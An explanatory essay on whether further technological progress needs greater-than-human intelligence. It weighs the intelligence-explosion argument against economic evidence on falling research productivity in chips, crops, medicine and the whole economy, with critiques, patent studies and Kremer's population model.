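# Does further technological progress need greater-than-human intelligence? The claim, the evidence and the argument for an intelligence explosion

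## The claim that progress will need minds better than ours

Technological progress is growth in what people know how to make and do. Over the past 150 years it has been fairly steady in the richest countries, and income per person in the United States has risen by about 2 percent a year. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, attributes that rise to ideas. A computer serves one worker at a time, but a spreadsheet program, once written, can serve a million. Because everyone can use an idea that one person finds, having more people search for ideas makes the world richer per person. On this account, progress depends on pooled human intelligence, meaning what people can work out together given their number, ability, knowledge, tools and organisation.

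Some writers hold that pooled human intelligence will not be enough for much longer. They expect technology to plateau without artificial intelligence (AI) or brain augmentation. Brain augmentation means raising human intelligence by genetic, surgical or computational methods. A further argument is that minds better than ours would build still better minds, faster and faster, in an "intelligence explosion".

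The philosopher Nick Bostrom put much of this into a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009). He wrote that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation, because every invention and theory has had to pass through a human intellect. The essay later describes a machine that designs a smarter version of itself, which does the same in turn, until within weeks or hours the process produces superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. But the claim that brain power limits the rate of progress is weaker than the claim that progress will plateau, and Bostrom also lists many ways to ease the limit without a new kind of mind, including schooling, infant nutrition, peer review and better tools for collaboration. The limit does not by itself imply that machines will rapidly improve themselves, which depends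 on several further claims.

### Four claims in one

1. Research yields less and less per person.
2. More people and better organisation cannot make up for this indefinitely.
3. Only machine minds or augmented human minds can make up for it.
4. Such minds would then improve themselves at growing speed.

Any of these can be true while the next is false. For example, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of a computer chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, the rate of improvement divided by the effective number of researchers, had fallen steeply. But chips kept improving because the industry kept adding researchers.

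Whether people can keep compensating for falling yields depends partly on why yields fall. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, an online study guide to one chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one reader blamed organisation: scientists and journals have multiplied, but the scientific community cannot absorb most of what they produce. Another reader, who had worked on graphene, blamed the subject matter. The first graphene paper, which led to a Nobel Prize, involved making the material, attaching a few wires and taking measurements at low temperature. Some years later, a publishable paper in the same area required a sandwich of graphene, boron nitride and more graphene, with wires in exact positions and every surface smooth. Reform could recover much of the lost yield if poor organisation is the cause, but if the easy experiments have run out, reform would help only once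 and the difficulty would keep rising. Falling yields are consistent with both explanations, and anecdotes are not enough to show which is right.

Human research effort may reach a limit, because populations may stop growing and the share of people who do research cannot exceed 100%. Even that would not show that progress needs better minds. Better instruments and software that don't amount to minds might be enough. Or there might be some other bottleneck, an input that limits progress however much of the other inputs one adds. If that input is energy, or the years it takes to see whether a treatment works, a superintelligence would face the same shortage and would have to find a way round it.

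Better minds could also keep progress going without an intelligence explosion. A population of AI researchers that grew by a few percent a year could sustain technological progress, as a growing human population did before. For progress to accelerate, each generation of machines would have to gain more ability than the next improvement requires. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the philosophers who expect such acceleration have not adequately supported their assumptions about growth.

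The claim that progress needs better minds is about necessity, while the claim that better minds would set off runaway growth is about sufficiency, so neither implies the other. An intelligence explosion could begin while human researchers were still making rapid progress. Machines might also be the only way to revive a stagnant civilisation, yet produce growth of no more than 2 percent a year. The same evidence can support one claim and weaken the other. The faster research yields fall, the stronger the case that humans will need help, and the weaker the case that self-improving machines would accelerate, since they would face falling yields too.

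### The arithmetic of research effort

Economists describe falling yields with an idea production function, a formula that links the growth of technology to research effort and to the level technology has already reached:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. For a whole economy, the usual measure is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. S is the effective number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much growth increases when more researchers work in parallel. When λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. It is below 1 when researchers partly duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how strongly returns diminish, as each improvement takes more effort than the last. If β were zero, a fixed team could sustain the same percentage growth for ever. α (alpha) is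 a constant that sets the scale.

Suppose λ and β both equal 1, and 1,000 researchers raise A by 2 percent a year. Once A has doubled, the same 1,000 people raise it by only 1 percent a year, and getting back to 2 percent takes 2,000 people (or 4,000 if λ is one half). If the number stays at 1,000, the first doubling of A takes 50 years, the next 100 and the one after that 200. Progress keeps slowing but never stops, so a fixed number of human researchers does not produce a plateau by itself. A plateau would require something else, such as the number of researchers shrinking towards zero or A meeting a physical ceiling that the formula leaves out.

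Jones's estimate for the US economy as a whole looks harsher than the example. He puts β at roughly 3 if λ is 1, so each time technology doubles, keeping its growth rate steady requires eight times as many researchers. Growth stays steady only if S^λ rises as fast as A^β, so the steady growth rate of technology is λ times the growth rate of S, divided by β. With Jones's values, the number of researchers must grow by 3 percent a year for technology to advance by 1 percent a year.

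Jones thinks that educating researchers better is unlikely to substitute for adding more of them. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, twenty years of schooling might double the effective workforce, but only once. Sustained growth would require researchers' ability to keep rising exponentially, and Jones sees essentially no evidence that schooling has that effect.

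The same arithmetic applies to machines. If minds ten times as productive replaced the 1,000 researchers in the example, growth would jump from 2 to 20 percent a year. Forty-five years later, technology would have grown tenfold and the growth rate would be back at 2 percent. A single increase in intelligence, however large, gives a long burst of progress before growth slows again. To sustain growth, the new minds would have to keep multiplying or keep getting better.

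### Faster minds, more minds, better minds

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines it as a system whose overall performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do work that other animals cannot.

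Human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work of a capable human expert in every field, need not be smarter than those experts. But people could copy it, and as Bostrom points out, each copy would start with everything its predecessors had learned. Enough copies would form a collective superintelligence, even if none of them were smarter than a human expert.

In the formula, copies add to S, but duplicated work reduces the gain. With λ at one half, ten times as many researchers give only about 3.2 times the growth. Greater speed can avoid this loss, because a single fast mind working on problems one after another doesn't duplicate anyone's work. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one. How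 much extra people help depends on the task. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* includes a 1924 experiment by Gordon, who found that averaging the guesses of larger groups gave better estimates of an object's weight. In 1952, however, Taylor and Faust found that groups of four did no better than pairs at puzzles like "twenty questions".

Quality has no obvious place in the formula. It differs from speed in practice, because humanity will not find a proof that would take it a billion years. The distinction is less clear in principle, since a person with enough paper and patience could carry out any computation by hand, including a machine's. Bostrom thinks the three forms differ in what they can do directly, but that each could eventually build the others, so they can all reach the same things in the long run.

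If progress is slowing because research yields are falling, it needs more research effort, which human-level AI in great numbers would supply. Diminishing returns, however steep, are therefore no reason to think that progress needs better minds. Better evidence would be problems that a better mind solved after many able people, with good organisation and plenty of time, had made no headway. Even then, one would have to rule out that this mind had simply put in more hours.

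### One bottleneck or many

The writer Magnus Vinding traces much of the disagreement to the word "intelligence". It can mean individual cognitive ability, roughly what IQ tests try to measure, or the ability to achieve goals in general. Sending a spaceship to the Moon takes intelligence in the second sense, and clever individuals are only part of what makes it possible.

Vinding uses this distinction to build two models of progress, which he treats as opposite ends of a spectrum. In the cognitive model, individual ability is by far the main bottleneck. Once machines surpass people at enough mental skills, the bottleneck disappears and the economy may double in months or weeks. In the many-factors model, mental ability is one important constraint among others, such as scientific instruments, manufacturing and energy. Removing that constraint leaves the others in place, so growth continues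 roughly on its old trend.

Vinding places the statistician I. J. Good, who set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, near the cognitive model, along with Ray Solomonoff, Vernor Vinge, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and Bostrom. He places Ramez Naam, Max More, Theodore Modis, Tim Tyler, the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher François Chollet near the many-factors model. Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler don't fit well with either model. They doubt that one self-improving system would take off alone, but think it quite likely that a whole economy of AI systems would grow explosively.

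Vinding favours the many-factors model. He argues that human brains do not seem to have grown in 20,000 years, while technology has advanced greatly, so culture and tools must account for most of the gain. He adds that computers have been far better than people at calculation for decades, yet world economic growth slowed from above 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s.

The point about brains is historically accurate. It shows that pooled human intelligence can rise enormously while individual ability stays the same, which counts against the view that the limit must be near. It doesn't show what would happen if individual ability rose. On that question, people who expect superintelligence prefer a comparison with chimpanzees. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares,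 concedes that intelligence is not a single quantity and can run into bottlenecks. Humans still far outstrip chimpanzees, and the page argues that a similar gap could open between machines and humans.

The growth figures are weaker evidence. Slower population growth explains part of the decline, and calculation may be the wrong skill to look at. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He likens production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, and expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while their machines for tasks already automated kept improving at the historical rate,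 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have occurred.

Progress has therefore depended more on breadth than on brilliance at a fixed set of tasks. This is a reason to doubt that a machine that excels at a few things would cause an explosion. It is a weaker objection to human-level AI, which by definition covers every intellectual field and would leave mainly physical constraints. If machines could also build the factories, mines and power stations, someone who accepts that progress has many bottlenecks could still expect explosive growth.

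Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Predicting Long-Term Technological Change*, regard debates of this sort as subjective, philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, more than about the technologies themselves. That seems a fair description of how people argue, but several of the claims have testable consequences.

Computer chips and crops test how fast the returns to research fall and whether extra researchers have made up for it. World population bears on how long they can keep doing so. The Polymath Project, in which mathematicians worked together online on open problems, tests whether better organisation helps, and drug development tests whether a shortage of thinking is what limits progress. The question for embryo selection, brain implants and brain emulation is whether they could raise human ability enough to matter. Mathematics in 2026 can help show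 what AI adds on problems that people had left open, and whether it succeeds through the quality of its thinking or through sheer effort. Examining Good's argument tests whether the logic of runaway growth holds. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, which now use AI to build better AI, provide the first measurements of whether this loop speeds up.

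## Computer chips and crops: more researchers for each improvement

Bloom and colleagues calculated the 18-fold rise in chip researchers from spending rather than a headcount. They divided companies' total research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men. The result, which they call the effective number of researchers, is how many the money could have hired.

The division matters because research budgets rise partly with salaries. Without it, a laboratory that kept the same staff for forty years would appear to be steadily increasing its research effort. The division also roughly adjusts for ability, since weaker recruits tend to earn less and so add less to the total. The drawback is that research budgets also pay for machines and materials, so the number of "effective researchers" partly reflects equipment and can grow faster than the headcount.

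Output is harder to define. Bloom and colleagues treat equal percentage improvements as equal amounts of output, so going from 1,000 transistors on a chip to 2,000 counts the same as going from 1 billion to 2 billion. Much of the later debate about their results stems from this choice.

### The chip calculation

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is a continuous growth rate of 35 percent a year (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by two years), and Bloom and colleagues assume this rate held from 1971 to 2014. Over the same 43 years, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold.

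Research productivity is the first figure divided by the second:

- 1971: 35 ÷ 1 = 35
- 2014: 35 ÷ 18 = 1.9

Productivity fell 18-fold over 43 years. It fell by an average of about 6.7 percent a year, close to the published 6.8 percent, and halved roughly every ten years.

Because the calculation holds output constant, the entire fall in research productivity comes from the rise in effort, so the result depends on the accuracy of the spending data. Those data cover 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, including largely forgotten firms such as Fairchild. Leaving such firms out would have made early effort look too small. It is hard to tell how much of each company's research was related to Moore's law. Semiconductors accounted for 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 and 8 percent by 2010. Productivity falls 8-fold when Bloom and colleagues weight each company's spending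 by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors, and 26-fold when they define relevant research more broadly.

For Intel alone, research productivity fell 347-fold, which led the blog Nintil to ask whether some companies had become worse at research. Intel's figure deserves little weight, because it mostly reflects the company's growth into a giant from a start-up that accounted for just 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971.

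Two further checks shrink the estimated decline but do not eliminate it. In the published article, Bloom and colleagues add a version that uses growth in the chip industry's total factor productivity instead of assuming steady doubling. On that measure, research productivity fell between 5-fold and 13-fold from 1975 to 2011. The second check allows for duplicated work. If λ, the exponent on research effort, is one half instead of 1, an 18-fold rise in effort is equivalent to only a 4-fold rise, and research productivity falls by about 3.4 percent a year. Chip research has become less productive in percentage terms in every version, though the 18-fold figure depends on choices that reasonable people could dispute.

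### Crops, medicine and companies

Bloom and colleagues measured the growth in average yield per acre of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat on American farms, smoothed to remove the effects of bad weather and pests. They preferred yield per acre to yield per farmer because tractors raise yield per farmer but have little to do with seed research. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015.

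Research on better seed grew much faster, rising 23-fold for corn and for soybeans, 11-fold for cotton and 6-fold for wheat between 1969 and 2009. Meanwhile, growth in corn yields slowed, so the productivity of corn research fell 52-fold. These figures are much smaller when research on pesticides and other crop protection is included. The fall for corn is then 12-fold, and the productivity of cotton research rises by about two thirds. The published abstract's claim that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look" is therefore slightly too strong.

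The published article gives two reasons to doubt that the results are due to farmers moving to poorer land, which would hold down average yields however good the seed. The acreage of some crops has shrunk, and land would have had to deteriorate implausibly fast to explain the results.

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of scientific publications on each disease. Productivity for cancer research rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, compared with just over one in 2006. The early rise suggests that a young field can become more productive before returns diminish. But this is a rough measure of research productivity, because screening, smoking and access to hospitals also affect how many people die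 of cancer or heart disease. Publication counts are also a poor measure of effort, since researchers may be splitting the same work into more papers.

The evidence from companies is broader but cruder. Among 469 listed American companies that Bloom and colleagues could follow over three decades, sales growth per unit of research effort fell about 9-fold. But a company can lose sales to a rival even when its research is as productive as ever. The published article therefore adds census data on manufacturers, whose research productivity fell by 7.8 percent a year. When Bloom and colleagues measured research effort there by the number of scientists instead of spending, the fall was still 6.0 percent a year. At least for manufacturing, this helps answer the worry that "effective researchers" are largely expensive equipment.

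New fields can open up while older ones run into diminishing returns, as electric power did after steam. If they appeared fast enough, research across the whole economy could stay as productive as ever, despite the declines in these individual cases. Bloom and colleagues therefore also compare total research effort in the United States with growth in total factor productivity. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort rose 23-fold while growth slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell 41-fold. On these figures, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

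### Why chips kept improving

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but it fell less for each 1 percent improvement in technology, because chips improved far faster than almost anything else. The exponent β in the idea production function is the percentage by which research productivity falls when technology improves by 1 percent. It equals the rate at which productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology improves, which is 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.2, for chips and roughly 5 ÷ 1.5, or more than 3, for the whole economy.

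The 2017 working paper gives an estimate for each field. For crops, the two ends of the range come from the two definitions of research effort. For the whole economy, the lower end comes from the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019), which repeats the calculation with other wage series. The last column is 2 to the power of β. Each time the technology doubles, research effort must rise by this factor to keep the technology's percentage growth steady.

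| Field | Change in research productivity per year | β | Effort needed after each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 1.1 times |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 23 to 147 times |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 | 14 to 79 times |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 | 13 to 111 times |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 6 times |
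| Listed companies' sales, three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 2 times |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −4.1% to −5.3% | 2.5 to 3.4 | 6 to 11 times |

The crop estimates are uncertain. Yields grow so slowly that a small error in their growth rate changes β a great deal, and corn yields have not doubled several times under modern breeding. In the appendix, β for American agriculture as a whole ranges from 1.5 to 2.8, depending on the wage series and on whether foreign research counts. The chip estimate is more robust, since it stays at 0.2 under all three wage series and chip density doubled more than twenty times during the period.

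Chips therefore have the mildest diminishing returns in the table. Each doubling took only about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. Research productivity fell quickly because the industry went through so many doublings, which were possible because demand for better chips justified hiring more and more researchers. Bloom and colleagues suggest that this demand comes from computing's usefulness across the whole economy.

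So success can itself lower research productivity, which means productivity alone can be a misleading measure of progress. If chip companies had kept their research effort at its 1971 level, the formula with β at 0.2 implies that growth in density would have slowed from 35 percent a year to about 9 percent by 2014. Research productivity would have fallen only 4-fold instead of 18-fold, but density would have risen about a thousandfold instead of three-million-fold.

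The online essay *Draft for comment* argues that ideas becoming harder to find does not imply stagnation, and that readers from outside economics have misunderstood the article on this point. That is right, but research effort has to keep rising for growth to continue. Bloom and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where one has to run to stay in place. They also say that slower growth in research effort may have contributed to the worldwide slowdown in productivity growth in the early 21st century.

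### Percentages or transistors

The most thorough critique of these results is *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues. Their main objection concerns what counts as an idea. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip, research productivity rose 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chips were gaining transistors about 1.16 million times faster with 18 times as many researchers. The same data show a steep fall in productivity if each idea instead adds a fixed percentage.

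Guzey and colleagues add that Bloom and colleagues change the unit from case to case. Bloom and colleagues measure the growth of crop yields in percentages, although yields have risen by a roughly constant number of bushels a year. Life expectancy has also risen along a roughly straight line since 1950, but they measure its growth in years. Guzey and colleagues calculate that using percentages for life expectancy would have given a 1.9-fold fall in the productivity of medical research. If each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last, which they find more plausible, they calculate that productivity rose 1.2-fold.

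Bloom and colleagues had conceded part of this in the working paper. They called their definition of an idea convenient and wrote that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" In the published article, they also argue that no ordinary measurement error could overturn the result. Research effort has doubled every 10 to 15 years in the cases they study, so for research productivity to have stayed constant, a better measure of output would have to show a growth rate that doubled just as often.

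That reply fails for chips, because the plain count of added transistors has accelerated even faster than that, so Guzey and colleagues have a strong point there. The two ways of counting are compatible. When β is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more in absolute terms as the technology advances, because better tools and earlier discoveries help, but adds less as a percentage of what already exists. Chips, with a β of 0.2, are in this range. When β is above 1, as in most of the crop estimates, each researcher adds less by both measures. Guzey and colleagues' point is therefore much weaker for corn. If corn gains the same number of bushels every year while research on corn seed has grown 23-fold, the bushels gained per researcher have fallen 23-fold.

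The right unit depends on the question. A short comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. It is the natural benchmark for judging whether living standards can keep rising as they have, since incomes have risen by a fairly steady percentage. But measuring against it can't show that clever ideas have become rarer, and Bloom and colleagues invited confusion when they used that language in articles for a general audience.

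Guzey and colleagues also object that the cases are weak evidence about research in general, because finding better transistors may get harder while finding entirely new technologies gets easier. Bloom has said in an interview that individual areas obviously slow down and that the question is whether enough new ones appear. The argument then depends mainly on figures for the whole economy, and so on total factor productivity, which Guzey and colleagues consider a terrible measure of innovation. It is an indirect measure, since it rises when workers move from badly run companies to well-run ones, even if nobody has invented anything.

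### Counting patents

Total factor productivity combines two steps, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. Economists with access to census records have tried to separate them. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) follows the patents of all US firms over 45 years and finds that the average number of patents per unit of research spending has risen. It also finds that patents respond to extra research at least as strongly as they used to. An earlier draft (2025) estimates that a firm with a 10 percent larger stock of past research spending took out about 2.5 percent more patents in 1977–81 and about 4.7 percent more in 2012–16.

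The magazine Asterisk gives the simpler ratio, patents per research dollar. The average firm's ratio rose by 50 percent after 1977, and although the figures vary too much between firms to be sure of an increase, they don't show a large fall. The extra patents don't seem to be trivial, since the number of "breakthrough" patents per research dollar has roughly tripled. The study identifies breakthrough patents by their wording, which must differ from that of earlier patents and resemble that of later ones. The patents for the telephone and the typewriter score highly on this test.

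The second step, from ideas to growth, has not weakened much either. Fort and colleagues find a fairly steady link between growth in a firm's patenting and growth in its output per worker. The growth that patents don't account for has declined, so firms now grow more slowly than firms with the same patent growth did forty years ago.

This contradicts Bloom and colleagues only to the extent that patents are a fair measure of ideas, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. The number of patents depends on what the patent office accepts and what firms find worth protecting. Fort and colleagues adjust for changes that affect all firms alike in a given five-year period, but they can't fully remove changes that affect some industries more than others. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent in the 2010s, and a software patent and a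 patent on a new alloy may not represent the same amount of discovery.

Patents per dollar of research had also been falling in earlier decades, according to work that the economist Zvi Griliches reviewed in 1994. Research may have recovered after that, or patenting habits may have changed. If companies increasingly use research to defend their market position, as Bloom and colleagues think possible, patents could increase without technology advancing any faster.

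The results on quality are mixed, too. In the 2025 draft, breakthrough patenting, adjusted for research effort, was flat or rising in the first half of the period and declined in the second. The stock market's valuation of patents became less responsive to research spending throughout the period. Asterisk interprets the lower valuations as a sign that markets reward good technology less than they used to, but valuations would also be lower if the technology itself had become less valuable.

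Still, the patent evidence somewhat weakens the case that firms were finding far fewer useful inventions per researcher. If they were, we would expect at least one of the better measures, such as citations by other firms, to show a clear and lasting fall, and the citation measure does not. The gap between the two studies is also smaller than their titles suggest, because most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity came before the patent data begin. Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole economy fell only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s.

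The two studies may agree about what sustained growth requires. Fort and colleagues link growth in output to *growth* in patenting. A firm that takes out a hundred patents every year has no patent growth, so by this relationship its patents don't raise its growth rate. To keep growing through invention, it has to patent more each year, which takes more research because patents per unit of research are roughly constant. This pattern among firms may not hold for a whole economy, since firms partly grow at one another's expense. If it does, it supports Bloom and colleagues' conclusion that steady percentage growth needs a rising research effort. In 2017, Bloom and colleagues suggested an alternative title for their own paper that was very close to "Growth is getting harder to find".

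### Laboratories or markets

If the problem is that research has become less productive, more intelligence is a direct remedy. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* says that if Bloom and colleagues are right, adding more researchers, and perhaps better ones, would be enough to bring back rapid growth, and AI could supply them. If firms are already producing good inventions that the economy fails to use, AI researchers would add to the stock of unused inventions.

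Asterisk makes the case for the second view. An economy becomes more productive when its firms improve and when its best firms take business from the rest. Asterisk cites research by Decker and co-authors, who found that the average American firm's productivity was growing as fast as before, while less productive firms had been gaining market share. Akcigit and Ates trace most of the loss of dynamism to a drop in the rate at which lagging firms catch up with leaders. The cause is unclear. Asterisk mentions market power, regulation and poor judgement by investors as possibilities, and better research would do little about any of them.

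Chips are the hardest case for this explanation. The transistor counts behind Moore's law come from chips that companies made and sold, so there was no stock of better designs that the market had neglected. The industry found buyers for every generation and still needed many more researchers to produce the next. The difficulty lay in the work itself, and for over forty years the industry met this difficulty with more research effort from humans of ordinary ability. More intelligence would also help, but some of the 18-fold rise in spending went on equipment that a cleverer engineer would still need.

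The answer is less certain for crops. Bloom and colleagues measured yields on working farms, which may lag behind what breeders have achieved because, as Asterisk points out, farmers may not hear of a better seed or may not want to risk planting it. Comparing farm yields with yields on experimental plots could show how much of the fall in research productivity comes from slow adoption. Slow adoption would have to explain a large share of the fall to matter, because research effort on corn and soybeans has grown so much faster than yields. Where breeding itself is the obstacle, more intelligence could help breeders choose better crosses or genetic changes, but they would still have to wait for the plants to grow.

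Research productivity in the economy as a whole fell 41-fold because research effort rose by a factor of 23 while growth in total factor productivity slowed by a factor of just under 2. Weak competition and slow adoption could plausibly explain the slowdown, and Fort and colleagues' evidence fits that explanation well. But they are unlikely to explain why 23 times as much research effort did not speed up growth. Markets would have had to get worse almost continuously since the 1930s, and fast enough to cancel nearly everything the additional researchers contributed, even in the decades after the Second World War, when growth was strong. Diminishing returns, with some duplicated work, are the more likely explanation.

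More intelligence could therefore ease the larger and older problem, that each percentage point of growth takes more and more researchers. So far people have coped by moving a rising share of a growing population into research. More intelligence would do less for the recent slowdown, where competition policy and faster adoption of technology may matter more.

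## World population: what happens when the supply of researchers stops growing

Research effort has grown partly because the world's population has grown, but in more than half of countries women already have too few children to replace the population. The effect on technology depends on whether the number of researchers keeps growing slowly, levels off or shrinks.

### More people, more inventors

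In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) tested the link between population and invention on a million years of history. In his model, each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so doubling the population doubles the number of inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

Nobody can measure the technology of 5000 BC directly, so Kremer uses population as a stand-in. He assumes, as Thomas Malthus did, that better technology in the past increased the number of people instead of making each person richer, so the level of technology determined the size of the population. He also assumes that the size of the population determined how fast technology improved. Together these assumptions imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size. This is faster than exponential growth, in which the percentage rate stays the same as the population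 gets larger.

The estimates fit this pattern until recently. Around the year 1, the world population was about 170 million and growing by about 0.06 percent a year. In 1900 it was 1.6 billion and growing by 0.8 percent, and in 1960 it was 3 billion and growing by 2 percent. In three alternative sets of population estimates, each additional billion people is associated with an extra 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points of annual growth.

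Many other things increased over those millennia, so Kremer looked for places that had developed separately. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between Eurasia, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the four regions had almost no contact until about 1500. They had started with similar technology. A larger region had room for more people, so it should have advanced faster and ended up more densely populated.

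| Region | Land area (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Density the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The larger regions had more advanced technology. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On the still smaller Flinders Island, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. If population had no effect on technology, the chance of four regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24.

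That is suggestive, but four regions is a very small sample, and land area brings other advantages. Eurasia also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate. The model predicts the regions' ranking better than it predicts the actual numbers. When Kremer fits it to the Old World, it predicts a population density in the Americas about a sixth of the estimated one. It also requires a stronger effect of population on growth than the world data show.

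Kremer's equations also provide a check on β, the strength of diminishing returns, over a much longer period than the twentieth century. If landowners receive a third of output, population growth should be proportional to population raised to the power 1 − β/3. With Jones's β of 3, the exponent is zero, so larger populations would not have grown faster, but Kremer's estimates of the exponent lie between 0.9 and 1.4. He considers a third a high estimate of land's share, but even a share of one tenth, in a version of the model with capital, gives an exponent of only 0.7. Diminishing returns may have been milder when people knew less, or people may have become better at inventing as populations grew, because cities let them specialise and exchange ideas.

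The world's population matters here, rather than any one country's, because ideas spread between countries. Kremer points out that Belgium's wealth does not depend on Belgians having invented most of what they use. A country with very few inventors can use inventions from elsewhere, but the world as a whole has no outside source of them.

Better technology used to lead to more people, and so to more inventors. This loop broke in the 1960s, when the growth rate of world population peaked. Incomes in the industrial countries had been rising for more than a century, and richer people tend to have fewer children.

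### When growth slows and when it stops

In the idea production function, technology (A) grows at a rate of α × S^λ × A^(−β), where S is the number of researchers. If S grows at a rate n, long-run technological growth is λn/β, the rate at which S^λ and A^β rise equally fast. With λ at 1 and β at 3, 1 percent annual growth in the number of researchers can sustain technological growth of 0.33 percent a year. If technology is growing faster than that today, its growth slows until it settles at that rate.

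If the number of researchers is constant, A^β rises by the same amount every year. Setting today's technology at 1 and its growth rate at g, its level after t years is:

A = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

With a constant number of researchers, technology can keep improving without limit, but progress becomes very slow. With β at 3 and growth of 1 percent a year today, the first doubling takes 233 years and the second nearly 1,900.

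If the number of researchers shrinks at a rate d, each year's addition to A^β is smaller than the last. Even an infinite number of such additions comes to a finite total, and technology approaches a ceiling:

A = (1 + βg/(λd))^(1/β)

The reason is easiest to see when λ is 1. If the workforce shrinks by 1 percent a year, all its future work will add up to only what today's workforce would do in 100 years. Technology therefore never gets beyond the level that a workforce of today's size would reach in a century.

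The table uses the same values, with λ at 1, β at 3 and growth of 1 percent today. Technology today is 1.

| Number of researchers | Annual growth after 100 years | Level after 100 years | Level after 500 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% a year | 0.44% | 1.8 | 7.6 | No limit |
| Constant | 0.25% | 1.6 | 2.5 | No limit |
| Shrinks 0.5% a year | 0.18% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 0.13% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

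Only a shrinking workforce produces a true plateau. During the first century, people would find it hard to tell this plateau from slowing growth, because growth falls a long way in all four cases. The plateau also arrives gradually. If the workforce shrinks by 1 percent a year, technology reaches 1.53 after 200 years, close to its ceiling of 1.59, and the workforce has fallen to 14 percent of its original size.

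The ceiling depends on λ and β. If researchers duplicate one another's work and λ is one half, the same history of growth implies a β of about 1.5, and the ceiling for a 1 percent decline rises from 1.6 to 2.5 times the starting level. For chips, with a β of 0.2 and density growing by 35 percent a year, the ceiling would be about 33,000 times the starting level, and chips would reach physical limits first. A shrinking workforce is a much greater threat to fields like crop breeding, where each improvement makes the next one far harder.

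*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) considers what happens if population falls. Most models of growth assume that population is constant or growing, but women in rich countries have fewer than two children on average, and Jones thinks the world's population may well decline in the long run instead of stabilising. In his model, living standards then stagnate while the population vanishes, an outcome he calls the Empty Planet. The alternative is an Expanding Cosmos, in which population and living standards both keep growing. Even a society that adopts the best possible policy on births can end up with an Empty Planet if it waits too long to do so.

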